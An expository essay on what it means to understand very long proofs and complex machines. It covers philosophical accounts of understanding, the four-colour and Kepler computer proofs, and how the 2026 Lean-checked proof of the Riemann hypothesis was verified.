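# Whether humans can understand machine-generated proofs and engineered systems that no single person fully knows

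## What it means to understand a proof or a machine

Mathematicians and engineers increasingly rely on proofs and machines that no single person fully knows. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with the AI model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of the prime numbers. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives its size as 175,187 files, or about 17 million lines of code. A day later, the maintainers of the checking software certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean community blog, 2026) and looked forward to work that would explain its ideas. Nobody could have read the whole proof in that time. Similarly, an ordinary laptop's processor contains billions of transistors, and nobody who works on it could make one alone, because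 the knowledge required is spread among circuit designers, chemists, programmers and optical engineers at many companies.

Do people understand such things? The answer depends partly on facts about proofs and chips, and partly on what one takes understanding to be.

### Informal and formal proofs

A mathematical proof is a chain of reasoning that leads from accepted assumptions to a conclusion. For example, an informal proof that the sum of two even numbers is even might read: "The numbers are 2*a* and 2*b*, and their sum is 2(*a* + *b*), which is even." Informal proofs are written in ordinary mathematical prose, the kind that mathematicians publish, and leave routine steps to the reader. Here the reader supplies the definition of "even" and the law of arithmetic that turns 2*a* + 2*b* into 2(*a* + *b*). A formal proof spells out every step according to stated rules, in a notation strict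 enough for a program to check.

A proof assistant is a program that people, and lately AI models, use to write and check formal proofs. Lean is the most used in recent work, and its users share a large library of mathematics called Mathlib. A small part of the program, the kernel, does the final checking, so users only have to trust the kernel.

In *Mathematical Understanding*, the logician Jeremy Avigad (2026) describes the usual view that an informal proof is correct if it gives good reason to think that a formal one exists. But a formal proof can be enormously long, and one wrong step invalidates it, so it is odd that a few pages of prose could give good reason to think one exists. Avigad replies that mathematicians gain their confidence by understanding the informal proof, not by running through a formal one in their heads. If that is right, understanding has always had a practical use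 in mathematics as a guard against error. A computer check can replace it as that guard, but doesn't supply the understanding.

### Two proofs about a chessboard

In 1946 the philosopher Max Black posed a puzzle that shows the difference on a small scale. The puzzle is whether 31 dominoes, each the size of two neighbouring squares, can exactly cover the 62 squares left when two diagonally opposite corners are removed from a chessboard. They cannot, and there are two very different ways to prove it.

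One way is to try every possible placement. A program goes through the board from left to right and top to bottom until it finds an empty square. All earlier squares are already full or missing, so the domino that covers this one must extend either right or down. The program tries one direction and moves on to the next empty square. When it gets stuck, it backs up and tries the other. With at most two choices for each of 31 dominoes, there are at most 2³¹ (about 2.1 billion) sequences of choices, and most fail early. Once all have failed, the program has proved the claim. *Why prove things?* (2007), an essay for general readers, treats this kind of brute force as perfectly legitimate, because the number of placements is finite and so the search must end.

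The other proof uses the colours of the squares. A domino covers one white square and one black, so 31 dominoes cover 31 of each. Diagonally opposite corners have the same colour. If both missing corners are white, 30 white squares and 32 black ones remain, so the dominoes cannot cover them.

Both arguments are conclusive, but only the colouring argument explains the result. In *On the Mechanical Creation of Mathematical Concepts*, the mathematician Asvin G. (2025) explains the difference in terms of information. One failed placement is almost no evidence about whether another would work, while counting the colours once rules out every placement. Choosing placements more cleverly would never lead to the count. A good chess player's sense that a position looks dangerous shortens a search, but it only ranks moves that were already available. Colouring adds a new move, and because the idea has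 a name, one person can teach it to another.

The gap between the two methods widens as the board grows. Bryant, Battleman and Heule (2026), in *Apply All, Prove Once*, ran a general-purpose solver on larger versions of the puzzle. The solver uses one yes-or-no variable for each position a domino could occupy and a list of clauses, either-or statements that together require exactly one domino on every square. This encoding does not include the squares' colours. On a 20-by-20 board, the solver's proof of impossibility ran to more than 65 million clauses.

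Bryant and colleagues then built the counting into their proof, which sweeps the board column by column and keeps a tally of the dominoes that stick out from each column into the next. A domino whose left half lies on a white square adds 1, one whose left half lies on a black square adds 2, and the tally keeps only the remainder on division by 3. Since 2 and −1 leave the same remainder, the tally in effect measures the surplus of white over black. The missing corner in the first column sets the tally at 2, and it stays 2 across every complete column. The missing corner in the last column requires it to be 1, a contradiction. This proof stays below a million clauses for boards up to about 140 by 140. It carries out the colouring argument one column at a time, and a reader who knew what the tally stood for could recover the explanation from it, though this would be very hard from the clauses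 alone.

Formal proofs can resemble the colouring, and informal ones can resemble the search. The computer scientist Lawrence Paulson (1996) wrote a formal proof of the chessboard result in Isabelle, another proof assistant, and built it around the colours. The proof is concise, and the steps that gave trouble concerned the sizes of finite sets, which a human reader takes for granted. Whether a proof explains anything is a separate question from whether a program can check it. In 2025 Asvin G. described, as a thought experiment, a certified 10,000-page Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that gave no insight into why the hypothesis is true. The certified proof that arrived the next year was far longer, but its length alone does not determine whether it contains ideas that people can use.

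### Knowing that, knowing how and understanding why

Someone who has only the search program's result knows *that* the dominoes do not fit, while someone who can write and run the program also knows *how* to settle such puzzles. Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing that from knowing how in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). Neither kind of knowledge requires knowing *why* the dominoes do not fit. Similarly, a technician in a chip factory may know exactly how to run an etching step to specification without being able to explain why the recipe works.

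The philosopher Alison Hills has given the best-known account of what is missing. In "Understanding Why" (2016), Hills describes it as a set of abilities. Let *p* be a fact and *q* the reason for it. A person who understands why *p* can, in suitable circumstances:

1. follow someone else's explanation of why *p*;
2. explain why *p* in their own words;
3. draw the conclusion *p* from the information that *q*;
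4. draw a similar conclusion *p′* from a similar reason *q′*;
5. give *q* as the explanation when told that *p*;
6. give *q′* as the explanation when told that *p′*.

A person can get through some of this by memory alone. The items about similar cases are more demanding. One example is whether a knight can start in one corner of a full chessboard, visit every square once and finish in the opposite corner. It can't, because a knight lands on a square of the other colour with each move, and the tour takes 63 moves, an odd number, so it must end on a different colour from the one it started on. Opposite corners are the same colour. Someone who understands the domino argument has a fair chance of working this out.

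They should also see the argument's limits. It shows that dominoes cannot cover a board with unequal numbers of white and black squares, but not that they can cover every board with equal numbers. The mathematician Ralph Gomory used a different argument to prove that the dominoes always fit when one white and one black square are missing. But if both neighbours of a white corner are removed, along with two other white squares elsewhere, 30 squares of each colour remain and no domino can cover the corner. A student who counts the squares on that board and concludes that the dominoes will fit has learned the argument without gaining control of it.

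Long proofs and complicated machines also call for the ability to repair an explanation when a step in it fails, which Hills's list only implies. Suppose that the tiles are now three squares long, in a straight line, and that only the top left corner is missing, so that 21 tiles would have to cover 63 squares. The two-colour argument fails, because a tile now covers two squares of one colour and one of the other, but it can be repaired by using three colours. If the rows and columns are numbered from 0 to 7, each square can be marked with the remainder when its row number plus its column number is divided by 3. Every tile then covers one 0, one 1 and one 2, so 21 tiles would need 21 of each. The full board has 21, 22 and 21 of them, and removing the top left corner leaves 20, 22 and 21, so the covering is impossible. Understanding why, in the sense that matters for proofs and machines, is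 the ability to explain a result, apply the explanation to changed cases and repair it when a step fails.

Not every philosopher thinks that these abilities go beyond knowledge. Paulina Sliwa has argued that understanding why something is so is simply knowing why it is so. On that view, a person who has heard "it's because of the colours" but can do nothing with it knows a little of the reason and therefore understands a little. The disagreement matters little here, because both sides can agree that this person lacks something that the solver of the knight problem has, and that being told more verdicts will not supply it.

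### Understanding a whole subject

Hills's account grew out of moral philosophy. Dishaw (2024) observes in *The Object of Moral Understanding* that most recent writers in that field take understanding to be understanding why a particular statement is true. That view is hard to apply to a proof with thousands of parts, and harder to apply to a chip, which is not a statement.

Jonathan Kvanvig argues in *The Value of Knowledge and the Pursuit of Understanding* (2003) that to understand a subject is to grasp how a whole body of information fits together, including which parts explain others and which make others likely. Catherine Elgin agrees that the whole is important but does not require every part of it to be true. For example, physicists understand gases partly through a model in which molecules take up no room, although real molecules do. In *True Enough* (2017), Elgin counts this as understanding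 as long as the model is responsive to the evidence and supports good inferences about real gases.

Avigad also explains understanding in terms of abilities, specifically in mathematics. At each point in mathematical reasoning there are a great many possible next steps, nearly all of which lead nowhere, and understanding is whatever enables a reasoner to find a useful one. A student who understands the concept of a group, a basic structure in algebra, can give the definition, recognise examples, tell different types apart, apply the theorems and so on. The list is open-ended, which Avigad regards as a merit because ordinary talk about understanding is open-ended too.

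One of Avigad's examples shows that even a short, correct proof can fail to explain its result. The number 5 is a sum of two squares, 2² + 1², and so is 13, which is 3² + 2². Their product, 65, is also a sum of two squares, 4² + 7², and the same holds for any two such numbers. High-school algebra proves this in a few lines, by showing that (*a*² + *b*²)(*c*² + *d*²) equals (*ac* − *bd*)² + (*ad* + *bc*)². The reader can check every step but has no idea where the formula came from. Another proof uses numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *i*² = −1, and defines the norm of such a number as *a*² + *b*². It is easy to show that the norm of a product is the product of the norms. Since the sums of two squares are exactly the norms, the product of two of them is also a sum of two squares. With 5 and 13, the multiplication is (2 + *i*)(3 + 2*i*) = 4 + 7*i*, whose norm is 16 + 49 = 65. Both proofs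 fit on half a page, and neither needs a computer.

Avigad also quotes Henri Poincaré, who wrote in 1908 that most people want to know not only whether each step of a proof is correct but why the steps come in that order. The proof by norms satisfies that wish, and Avigad notes that it gives even experts a warm feeling. But that feeling is not a reliable sign of understanding. *Surprise! Why Insightful Solution Is Pleasurable* describes an experiment in which chess players solved the domino puzzle faster than other people and were more certain of the answer, but reported less surprise and pleasure.

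### Where the accounts disagree

All these accounts agree about the colouring argument, but they differ over larger objects. A specialist might be able to explain, adapt and mend one lemma (an intermediate result) in a very long proof without knowing what the lemma is for. By Hills's standard, this specialist understands why the lemma is true, but by Kvanvig's, the specialist does not yet understand the proof. Another reader might see clearly how the main parts support one another but be unable to mend any of them. Kvanvig can credit this reader with a good deal of understanding, and Hills with rather little. The accounts are closer than these cases suggest, because seeing what a lemma is for is itself an ability, and Avigad would put it on the list. But a person can have either ability without the other, so saying that she understands the proof does not specify which one she has.

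The accounts also disagree about simplified models. A circuit designer treats a transistor as a perfect switch, although real transistors leak current when they are off. On Elgin's account, the designer still understands the circuit. Hills requires the explanation to be true, so on that account the designer understands the circuit only as far as the simplification does no harm. Engineers rely on such simplifications, and if a standard ruled them all out, almost nobody would count as understanding any machine.

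The sharpest disagreement is over whether machines can understand. Avigad sets aside the question of what produces the abilities, and says that students, experts, algorithms, neural networks and whole communities of mathematicians may have them. On this account, an AI system that can explain a theorem, adapt the proof and repair it understands the theorem. Kvanvig describes grasping as something internal to a mind, so for him good performance would not settle the question. The abilities approach has a clear advantage for both proofs and chips, because understanding can be tested by presenting a changed case or a proof with a broken step and checking the response.

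### Who understands, and what "can" means

That test can be applied to a single person, a group, or a group using machines. A group may have the required abilities between its members if one can explain the first half of a proof, another can explain the second, and together they can find and fix a fault. Or it may have them only with the help of machines, as when engineers need software to find and correct errors in a chip design. The answers can differ for the same object. No engineer understands the whole of a modern processor, but the company's engineers, with their software, might understand it together. If each of them understands one piece and nobody can tell which piece a fault lies in, the group fails the test, however expert its members are.

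"Can" is also ambiguous. It may mean that people are able to understand something now, with the knowledge and explanations they already have. It may mean that someone could come to understand it within a lifetime, given good teaching. Or it may mean that a human kind of mind could understand it in principle, given as much time and memory as it needed.

The domino puzzle shows the difference between the first two meanings. Many people who cannot solve it unaided follow the colouring argument within a minute of hearing it. Smaller hints also help. *Insight into the ten-penny problem* reports that more people found the solution when the psychologists Craig Kaplan and Herbert Simon made the crucial features of the board more conspicuous. So the fact that nobody understands a proof today is weak evidence that nobody could learn to understand it.

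The claim that a person could in principle understand a proof is stronger than the claim that they could read it. Anyone with unlimited time can read any finite proof, but to understand it, there has to be an explanation for them to find. At one clause a second, eight hours a day, a person could read the solver's 65 million clauses about the 20-by-20 board in a little over six years. They would then know that the dominoes do not fit, but not necessarily why.

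## Whether a proof must be short enough for a person to survey

In 1976 the mathematicians Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem using about 1,200 hours of computer time. According to the theorem, four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two countries with a common border have the same colour. Three years later, in "The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance", the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that mathematicians had to accept either that the theorem was still unproved or that the concept of proof had changed.

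### How the four-colour proof works

If some maps needed five colours, there would be one with as few countries as possible, and four colours would be enough for every smaller map. The proof's strategy is to show that this smallest map cannot exist. Alfred Kempe devised the strategy in 1879, and Appel and Haken describe their methods as extensions of the valid parts of his.

Suppose the smallest map that needs five colours contains a country with exactly four neighbours. Without that country, the rest of the map can be coloured with four colours. If the neighbours use at most three of them, a colour is free for the missing country. Otherwise the neighbours are, in order, red, green, blue and yellow. Consider the red neighbour and all the red and blue countries connected to it through other red and blue countries. If they do not include the blue neighbour, swapping red and blue among them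 turns the red neighbour blue and frees red for the missing country. If they do include the blue neighbour, they and the missing country form a loop that separates the green neighbour from the yellow one, so the same kind of swap works with green and yellow. In both cases four colours are enough for the whole map, which contradicts the assumption that it needs five.

Mathematicians call a small arrangement of countries a configuration. A configuration is reducible if an argument of this kind shows that it cannot occur in the smallest map. A set of configurations is unavoidable if every candidate for the smallest map contains at least one of them. Finding an unavoidable set of reducible configurations therefore proves the theorem. Kempe thought he had such a set, consisting of a country with two, three, four or five neighbours. But his argument for five neighbours uses two swaps that can interfere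 with each other. Percy Heawood found the mistake 11 years later.

Appel and Haken used many larger configurations in place of the country with five neighbours. They found these configurations with a bookkeeping method that Heinrich Heesch had introduced. Each country with *k* neighbours gets a charge of 6 − *k*. Since Kempe had ruled out countries with fewer than five neighbours, only those with exactly five have a positive charge. The charges on the whole map always add up to 12. Moving charge between neighbouring countries does not change this total, so some country must still have a positive charge afterwards. A list of all the arrangements that can surround such a country is an unavoidable set.

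For example, we can move 1/5 of a unit from each country with five neighbours to each of its neighbours that has seven or more. A country with five neighbours then stays positive only if at least one of its neighbours has five or six. A country with seven neighbours starts at −1 and becomes positive only if at least six of its neighbours have five each. Two of those six must then border each other. Countries with eight or more neighbours never become positive. So every candidate map contains a country with five neighbours next to one with five or six.

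Nobody has proved those two pairs reducible, so Appel and Haken needed more elaborate rules and larger configurations. Their set had 1,936 configurations at first and 1,482 after trimming, according to Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026). A simpler 1997 proof by Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas used 633. Proving a configuration reducible requires considering every colouring of the ring of countries around it, and each country added to the ring roughly triples the number of colourings. The largest rings in the 1976 proof have 14 countries, which can be coloured in 199,291 ways, counting colourings that differ only by exchanging colours as one.

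### Tymoczko's argument

Secco and Pereira (2017), in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, reconstruct Tymoczko's reasoning roughly as follows:

1. Mathematical proofs are convincing, surveyable and formalisable.
2. The four-colour proof is convincing and formalisable, but it is not surveyable, because nobody could check its calculations in a lifetime.
3. Mathematicians accept the calculations because they trust computers, and this trust rests on empirical evidence.
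4. The proof therefore relies on an experiment, and people know the theorem only a posteriori, that is, partly from experience.

Philosophers traditionally held that mathematical knowledge is a priori, meaning that it comes from reasoning alone. Tymoczko argues that anyone who accepts the four-colour theorem must give up that belief, along with the belief that mathematics relies on proofs and never on experiments.

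The second premise is true, but the computer was only part of the reason. Appel and Haken, quoted in Thomas's *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* (1998), said a reader faced 50 pages of text and diagrams, 85 pages with almost 2,500 more diagrams, and 400 pages of microfiche. As far as Thomas knew, nobody had independently checked even the hand-checkable part in full. He and his three colleagues tried, soon gave up and wrote their own proof. The handwork in Appel and Haken's proof included about ten thousand cases, and Appel's 13-year-old daughter did much of it, as Paulson recalls in *When is a computer proof a proof?* (2023). According to Appel, listeners over forty at an early talk could not believe a proof by computer, and those under forty could not believe 700 pages of hand calculation.

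The meaning of "survey" is also unclear. Secco and Pereira observe that Tymoczko sometimes means taking in a proof at a glance and sometimes means checking every step. They suggest using the philosopher O. Bradley Bassler's 2006 distinction between local and global surveyability. A proof is locally surveyable if a person can follow each step, and globally surveyable if a person can see why the steps are enough to prove the theorem. The four-colour proof is globally surveyable, since its plan fits into a few paragraphs, but it is not locally surveyable. The solver's proof about the 20-by-20 chessboard is locally surveyable, given enough patience, but not globally.

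A new proof of the four-colour theorem makes the overall argument easier to check, though it adds cases. *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations* (Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 8,200 configurations, none of which a person needs to look at. Its programs sort more than 2¹⁰⁰ possible neighbourhoods into manageable groups, and a computer with 256 cores completes all the checks in a couple of hours. Inoue and colleagues wrote the argument, including the code, for people to read and verify, and left only the running of the programs to the machine. A reader can therefore check that the calculation would prove the theorem if it came out as reported, but has to trust that it did.

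### Whether checking is part of proving

The philosopher Paul Teller rejected the first premise in a 1980 reply. He argued that surveying is how people find out whether something is a proof, and has no bearing on whether it is one. A good mathematician's proof does not become a proof in a new sense of the word just because Teller cannot follow it, and the same holds for a computer's proof that no mathematician can follow. The mathematician E. R. Swart added that proof by cases is an ordinary method. The cases may be few enough to check in one's head or too many to check without a machine, and no sharp line divides the two.

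Teller's reply refutes the claim that the concept of proof must change, but it doesn't explain how anyone knows that the four-colour theorem has a proof. Tymoczko had written that no mathematician had seen a proof of the theorem, or even "a proof that it has a proof".

Tyler Burge addressed this problem in "Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds" (1998). A person working through a long proof relies on memory to retain the earlier lines. Her memory has to be reliable, but it only preserves what her reasoning established, and evidence of its reliability is not one of her reasons for believing the theorem. Burge held that testimony can work the same way. Someone who understands what another person presents as true may accept it unless there is a reason for doubt, and Burge extended this to computer output. If that is right, a person could know the four-colour theorem a priori without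 doing any of the calculation.

The comparison with memory is least convincing for new software. Programmers expect new programs to contain mistakes, and they come to trust them through experience, by testing them and comparing their results with those of other programs. But Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out in 1980 that trust in long hand calculations also depends on experience, because people who add up long columns of figures know from experience how often they make mistakes. In their view, computers introduced nothing new in this respect.

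The logician Dag Prawitz agreed with Tymoczko that people know the four-colour theorem only a posteriori, but denied that this makes it less certain, since a computer's report that it has found a proof may deserve more trust than a person's. Prawitz's position is the most plausible of these because it accepts that trust in programs depends on experience, without requiring anyone to doubt the theorem or redefine "proof".

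### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler conjectured that no arrangement of equal balls fills more space than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges, which fills about 74 per cent. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, with important help from his student Samuel Ferguson. Hales reduced the problem to about 5,000 possible arrangements of balls around a central one. He used a computer to show that none improves on the grocers' arrangement, by solving about 100,000 linear programming problems (finding the largest value of a quantity subject to linear constraints). The proof had about 250 pages of text and 3 gigabytes of programs and data.

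The *Annals of Mathematics* appointed twelve referees to check Hales's proof. After several years they reported that they had found no errors and were 99 per cent certain the proof was correct, but they could not certify it without checking every line of the code, and they had no energy left to continue. The journal published the proof in 2005. By then Hales had started a project to write a formal proof, which he and his collaborators finished in 2014. According to *Truth Without Comprehension* (Yu and Jia, 2025), the formal proof is roughly half a million lines long and expands into hundreds of millions of elementary steps when the proof assistant checks it.

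The formal proof settled the referees' doubts, but it is much harder to read than the text they gave up on. If a proof had to be surveyable, Hales's later work would be further from being a proof than his earlier work, even though mathematicians have better reason to believe it. A readable length also doesn't guarantee that a proof is correct. In 1993 Wu-Yi Hsiang published a 100-page proof of the conjecture in a mathematical journal. Other mathematicians soon found errors in it, and most do not accept it. Kempe's much shorter argument contained a mistake that went unnoticed for 11 years.

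### A proof of 200 terabytes

Three whole numbers form a Pythagorean triple if the squares of the smaller two add up to the square of the largest, as with 3, 4 and 5. The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem is whether one can colour every positive whole number red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed that this is possible for the numbers from 1 to 7,824 but not for the numbers from 1 to 7,825.

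One half of the result is much harder to prove than the other. Proving that a colouring exists only requires showing one, and a patient person could check it, because the range contains fewer than 10,000 triples. Proving that no colouring of the numbers up to 7,825 works requires excluding 2⁷⁸²⁵ possibilities, a number with 2,356 digits. The researchers divided the problem into about a million parts, and a solver excluded most possibilities in bulk. If 3 and 4 are red, for instance, 5 must be blue, and each such consequence leads to others until two of them conflict. The record of these deductions takes up 200 terabytes. A person reading one 3,000-character page a minute, day and night, would need more than 120,000 years to read it.

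In *When is a computer proof a proof?*, Paulson has no doubt that this is a mathematical proof. He compares it with facts that only a calculation could establish. The largest prime known when he wrote had 24,862,048 digits, and saying that it is prime is essentially the same kind of claim as saying that 2 is prime. It would be strange to say that only the claim about 2 has a proof.

Paulson also suggests that people could gain some confidence in the 200 terabytes by checking small parts chosen at will. Yu and Jia reply, correctly, that even billions of samples would give very little assurance. If someone checks a million random steps and finds no mistake, the share of bad steps is probably below three in a million. A proof with a trillion steps could still contain nearly three million bad ones, and even one is too many. The good reason to accept the result is that a separate program checked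 every step.

Bassler's distinction helps less here than with the four-colour theorem. A person can understand the plan of the search and see why its success would prove the result, but the plan doesn't show why the limit is 7,825. In the four-colour proof, a person can see from the charges why every map must contain one of the listed configurations. Even so, Carsten Thomassen, who worked on the 2026 proof, told Quanta Magazine that he still wants a proof that doesn't use a computer.

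### Whether an unread derivation is a proof

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 reopened the dispute. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide, lists the complete proof as accepted by two independent kernels. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard on the proof: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

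The following month De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argued that proofs have had to be intelligible and shareable to do their job of justifying mathematical beliefs. This justification is special because anyone who doubts a proof can in principle check it alone, although mathematicians often take one another's word for results outside their own field. Such proofs are usually incomplete and often contain small mistakes, but mathematicians trust them because they have developed public ways of finding gaps and errors over centuries. A derivation that nobody has read does not meet this standard, even if every line is correct.

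This account has some merit. In *Accepted proofs*, Granville (2023) discusses flawed proofs that mathematicians could correct because the plan behind them was robust. Readers can make such repairs only if they understand what each part of the argument is for. A correct formal proof needs no repair, but adapting it to a different theorem requires the same understanding.

The words "in principle" are ambiguous. If they allow unlimited time, the Riemann derivation counts as a proof. If they mean what one person can manage in a working life, some accepted human proofs may not count either, such as the classification of finite simple groups, which fills more than ten thousand journal pages. De Toffoli and Duede could answer that a proof need only be shareable among experts who divide the work. But then the Riemann derivation could fail to be a proof today and become one in ten years, once enough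 people had studied it, even though its text had not changed.

On the opposing view, a valid derivation from accepted assumptions is a proof whether or not anyone reads it. This avoids the oddity and fits the way mathematicians speak when they say that an argument was correct all along. But even if a valid derivation of the Riemann hypothesis was possible in 1859, nobody had proved the hypothesis then. To have proved a theorem, people must also have good reason to believe that a particular derivation is valid, either from reading it or from having a program check it.

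Both sides can therefore agree that in the Riemann case a derivation exists, there is strong reason to think it valid, and nobody yet understands why the theorem is true. Calling the derivation a proof doesn't affect whether people should believe the theorem or use it in further work. The choice matters more for credit and effort. If an unread derivation is a proof, a mathematician who later explains it may seem to be tidying up finished work, whereas on De Toffoli and Duede's account the work is still unfinished. Prize committees and journals could reward explanation without settling what counts as a proof. It is clearer to call any valid derivation a proof and to ask separately whether people can survey it and whether they understand it. Fortnow keeps these questions apart in *The Purpose of Proofs* (2026) when he asks whether readers would be satisfied by a fully verified proof of a famous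 conjecture if they could not understand the proof.

### A readable version of every proof

Yu and Jia propose a rule that would keep very long proofs accessible to people. Every verifier *a* has a budget β(*a*) for time and effort, and a tolerance δ(*a*) for how far a simplified version may depart from the original. For each verifier, every proof *P* must have a version that fits within β(*a*), departs from *P* by no more than δ(*a*), and passes *a*'s check. A specialist with a year and a student with an afternoon would get different versions of the same proof.

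One way to make such versions is to replace the deeper parts of a proof with cryptographic hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters the text they stand for. A reader can use a hash to confirm that the missing part is the same one a program checked earlier, but the hash doesn't explain that part. The verifiers in the proposal also include machines, so a version can satisfy the rule for a machine without being readable by people.

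It is harder to measure how far a version departs from the original, and Yu and Jia acknowledge that there is no standard measure. If large departures are allowed, "a computer excluded every case" would count as a version of the 200-terabyte proof, but if only small ones are allowed, there may be no version short enough to read. Logicians have shown that some theorems have no substantially shorter proof within a given formal system, and Yu and Jia accept that their rule may fail for some proofs. In that case, they write, mathematics would divide into a part that humans can understand and a part that they cannot.

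The proposal is more useful as a standard for publishing than as an axiom, since no axiom can create a readable explanation. Inoue and colleagues already meet such a standard with a text that explains why their programs settle the four-colour theorem. For the Pythagorean triples, an equally faithful text could describe the search, but nobody yet knows how it could explain why no valid colouring reaches 7,825.

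## What a computer check of a proof establishes

Levent Alpöge, who works at the AI company Anthropic, released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis only as Lean code, explaining that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, 2026). Anyone who believes the theorem because of this proof is relying on a computer check of the code, so how far that belief is justified depends on what the check involves.

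### How Lean checks a proof

Lean treats every statement as a type and a proof of the statement as an object of that type. Programmers use types to prevent mistakes such as adding a number to a name, and Lean uses them to prevent mistakes in logic. A proof of "*A* implies *B*", for example, is a function *f* that turns any proof of *A* into a proof of *B*. If *a* is a proof of *A*, then *f*(*a*) is a proof of *B*. A program can confirm this by checking that *f* expects a proof of *A* and that *a* is one.

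A whole proof is one very large expression of this kind, called the proof term. People and AI models generally write commands, which Lean expands into the proof term, instead of writing the term directly. The kernel then works out the term's type and accepts the proof only if that type is the statement being proved.

The statement uses definitions, which rest on further definitions. The proof may also use axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. Of the three standard axioms, one makes two statements equal if each implies the other, another lets a proof choose an element from any nonempty collection, and the third lets a proof treat equivalent objects as equal after grouping them into classes. Lean uses type theory, while most mathematicians think of set theory as their foundation, but this makes little difference. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026)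 cites a 1997 paper by B. Werner that translates between set theory and a type theory like Lean's, although translating the type theory into set theory needs extra axioms about very large sets.

If the kernel works properly, a successful check establishes that the statement follows from the axioms, but the statement may not be the one people had in mind.

### Buzzard's four questions

On 12 November 2026, eight days before Alpöge's release, Kevin Buzzard published a guide to such checks in the Xena blog's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Before relying on AI-written Lean code, Buzzard advised, people should ask four questions:

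1. Does the formal statement say what mathematicians mean?
2. Does the code compile, so that Lean gets through all of it without errors?
3. Does the code prove that statement, rather than one that merely looks like it?
4. Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel?

Buzzard illustrates the first question with a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem. In this version, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* when *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* are natural numbers and *n* is at least 3. In Lean, 0 is a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. People would discover this mistake when nobody could prove the statement. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous because it can have a valid proof. OpenAI published Lean code with 290 of the theorems it released in October 2026, and in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader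 who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume so.

The second question depends mostly on hardware. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own computer ran out of memory. Anthropic had to lend him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

The third question arises because a large body of code can change what familiar names mean. To deal with this, someone writes the statements in a short challenge file that imports only Mathlib, and a program called Comparator checks that the code proves exactly those statements. Comparator's page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, lists what the guarantee depends on, including a correct kernel and a working sandbox, which stops the code from interfering with the rest of the computer.

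### The checks on the Riemann proof

Alpöge's code proves five main theorems. Two are versions of the Riemann hypothesis, and three concern Dirichlet *L*-functions, which number theorists use to study the primes that end in 7, for example. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that every file had compiled by 16:43 Universal Time on the day of the release, and that the five theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Smaller machines took longer, and *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (Schiller, 2026) reports a run of 52 hours on 20 cores.

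To answer the third question, Sutherland compared the code with a challenge file. With the parts of Mathlib beneath it, this file came to 51,692 declarations, a declaration being a single definition, theorem or axiom. All five theorems matched. By 22:05, four checkers had accepted the proof:

| Checker | What it is | What it accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's official kernel | The standard checker | All 175,187 files, one by one |
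| nanoda | A separate checker in the language Rust | The full proof, in 27 minutes 42 seconds on 80 threads |
| lean4lean | A checker written in Lean | All 175,187 files, five of them after Sutherland raised a step limit |
| con-leche | A checker with a proof of its own soundness | The full proof of 1,468,418 declarations, in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads |

The count of declarations varies slightly between runs, and nanoda counted 1,484,729 when Rubinstein ran it. "The full proof" means an exported file of about 62 gigabytes that lists every declaration. Because this file is plain data, malicious instructions in the source code could not interfere with the checkers that read it. Lean's official kernel was still checking the file that evening. The next day, the Lean community blog reported that the kernel had accepted it too, and that dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained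 the same file.

### The twenty lines that a person has to read

That leaves Buzzard's first question. No program can settle it, but answering it requires little reading. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* counts 19 lines for all five statements and a few more for the list of axioms.

The Riemann zeta function, ζ(*s*), is the sum 1 + 1/2*ˢ* + 1/3*ˢ* + … when the real part of the complex number *s* is greater than 1. Mathematicians extend it to every other complex number except 1. Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis is that if ζ(*s*) = 0 and *s* is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of *s* is ½.

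The zeta function is zero at every negative even number, so without the first exception *s* = −2 would be a counterexample. The second exception excludes 1, where the zeta function has no value. Every function in Lean has a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns it a value at 1, about −0.977. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll wrote this part of Mathlib and describe it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). When Loeffler first announced a formal statement of the hypothesis, it did not exclude 1, and Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the danger. If the assigned value had been 0, the statement would have been false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers. The value is not 0, so the condition makes no difference, but experts had to notice the question before anyone could check it.

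A careful reader also wants to know that Mathlib's zeta function is the right one, and can check this without following its complicated construction. Mathlib contains proofs that the function equals the sum above wherever the real part of *s* is greater than 1, and that it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. By a standard theorem of complex analysis, only one function has both properties, so Mathlib's function is the right one.

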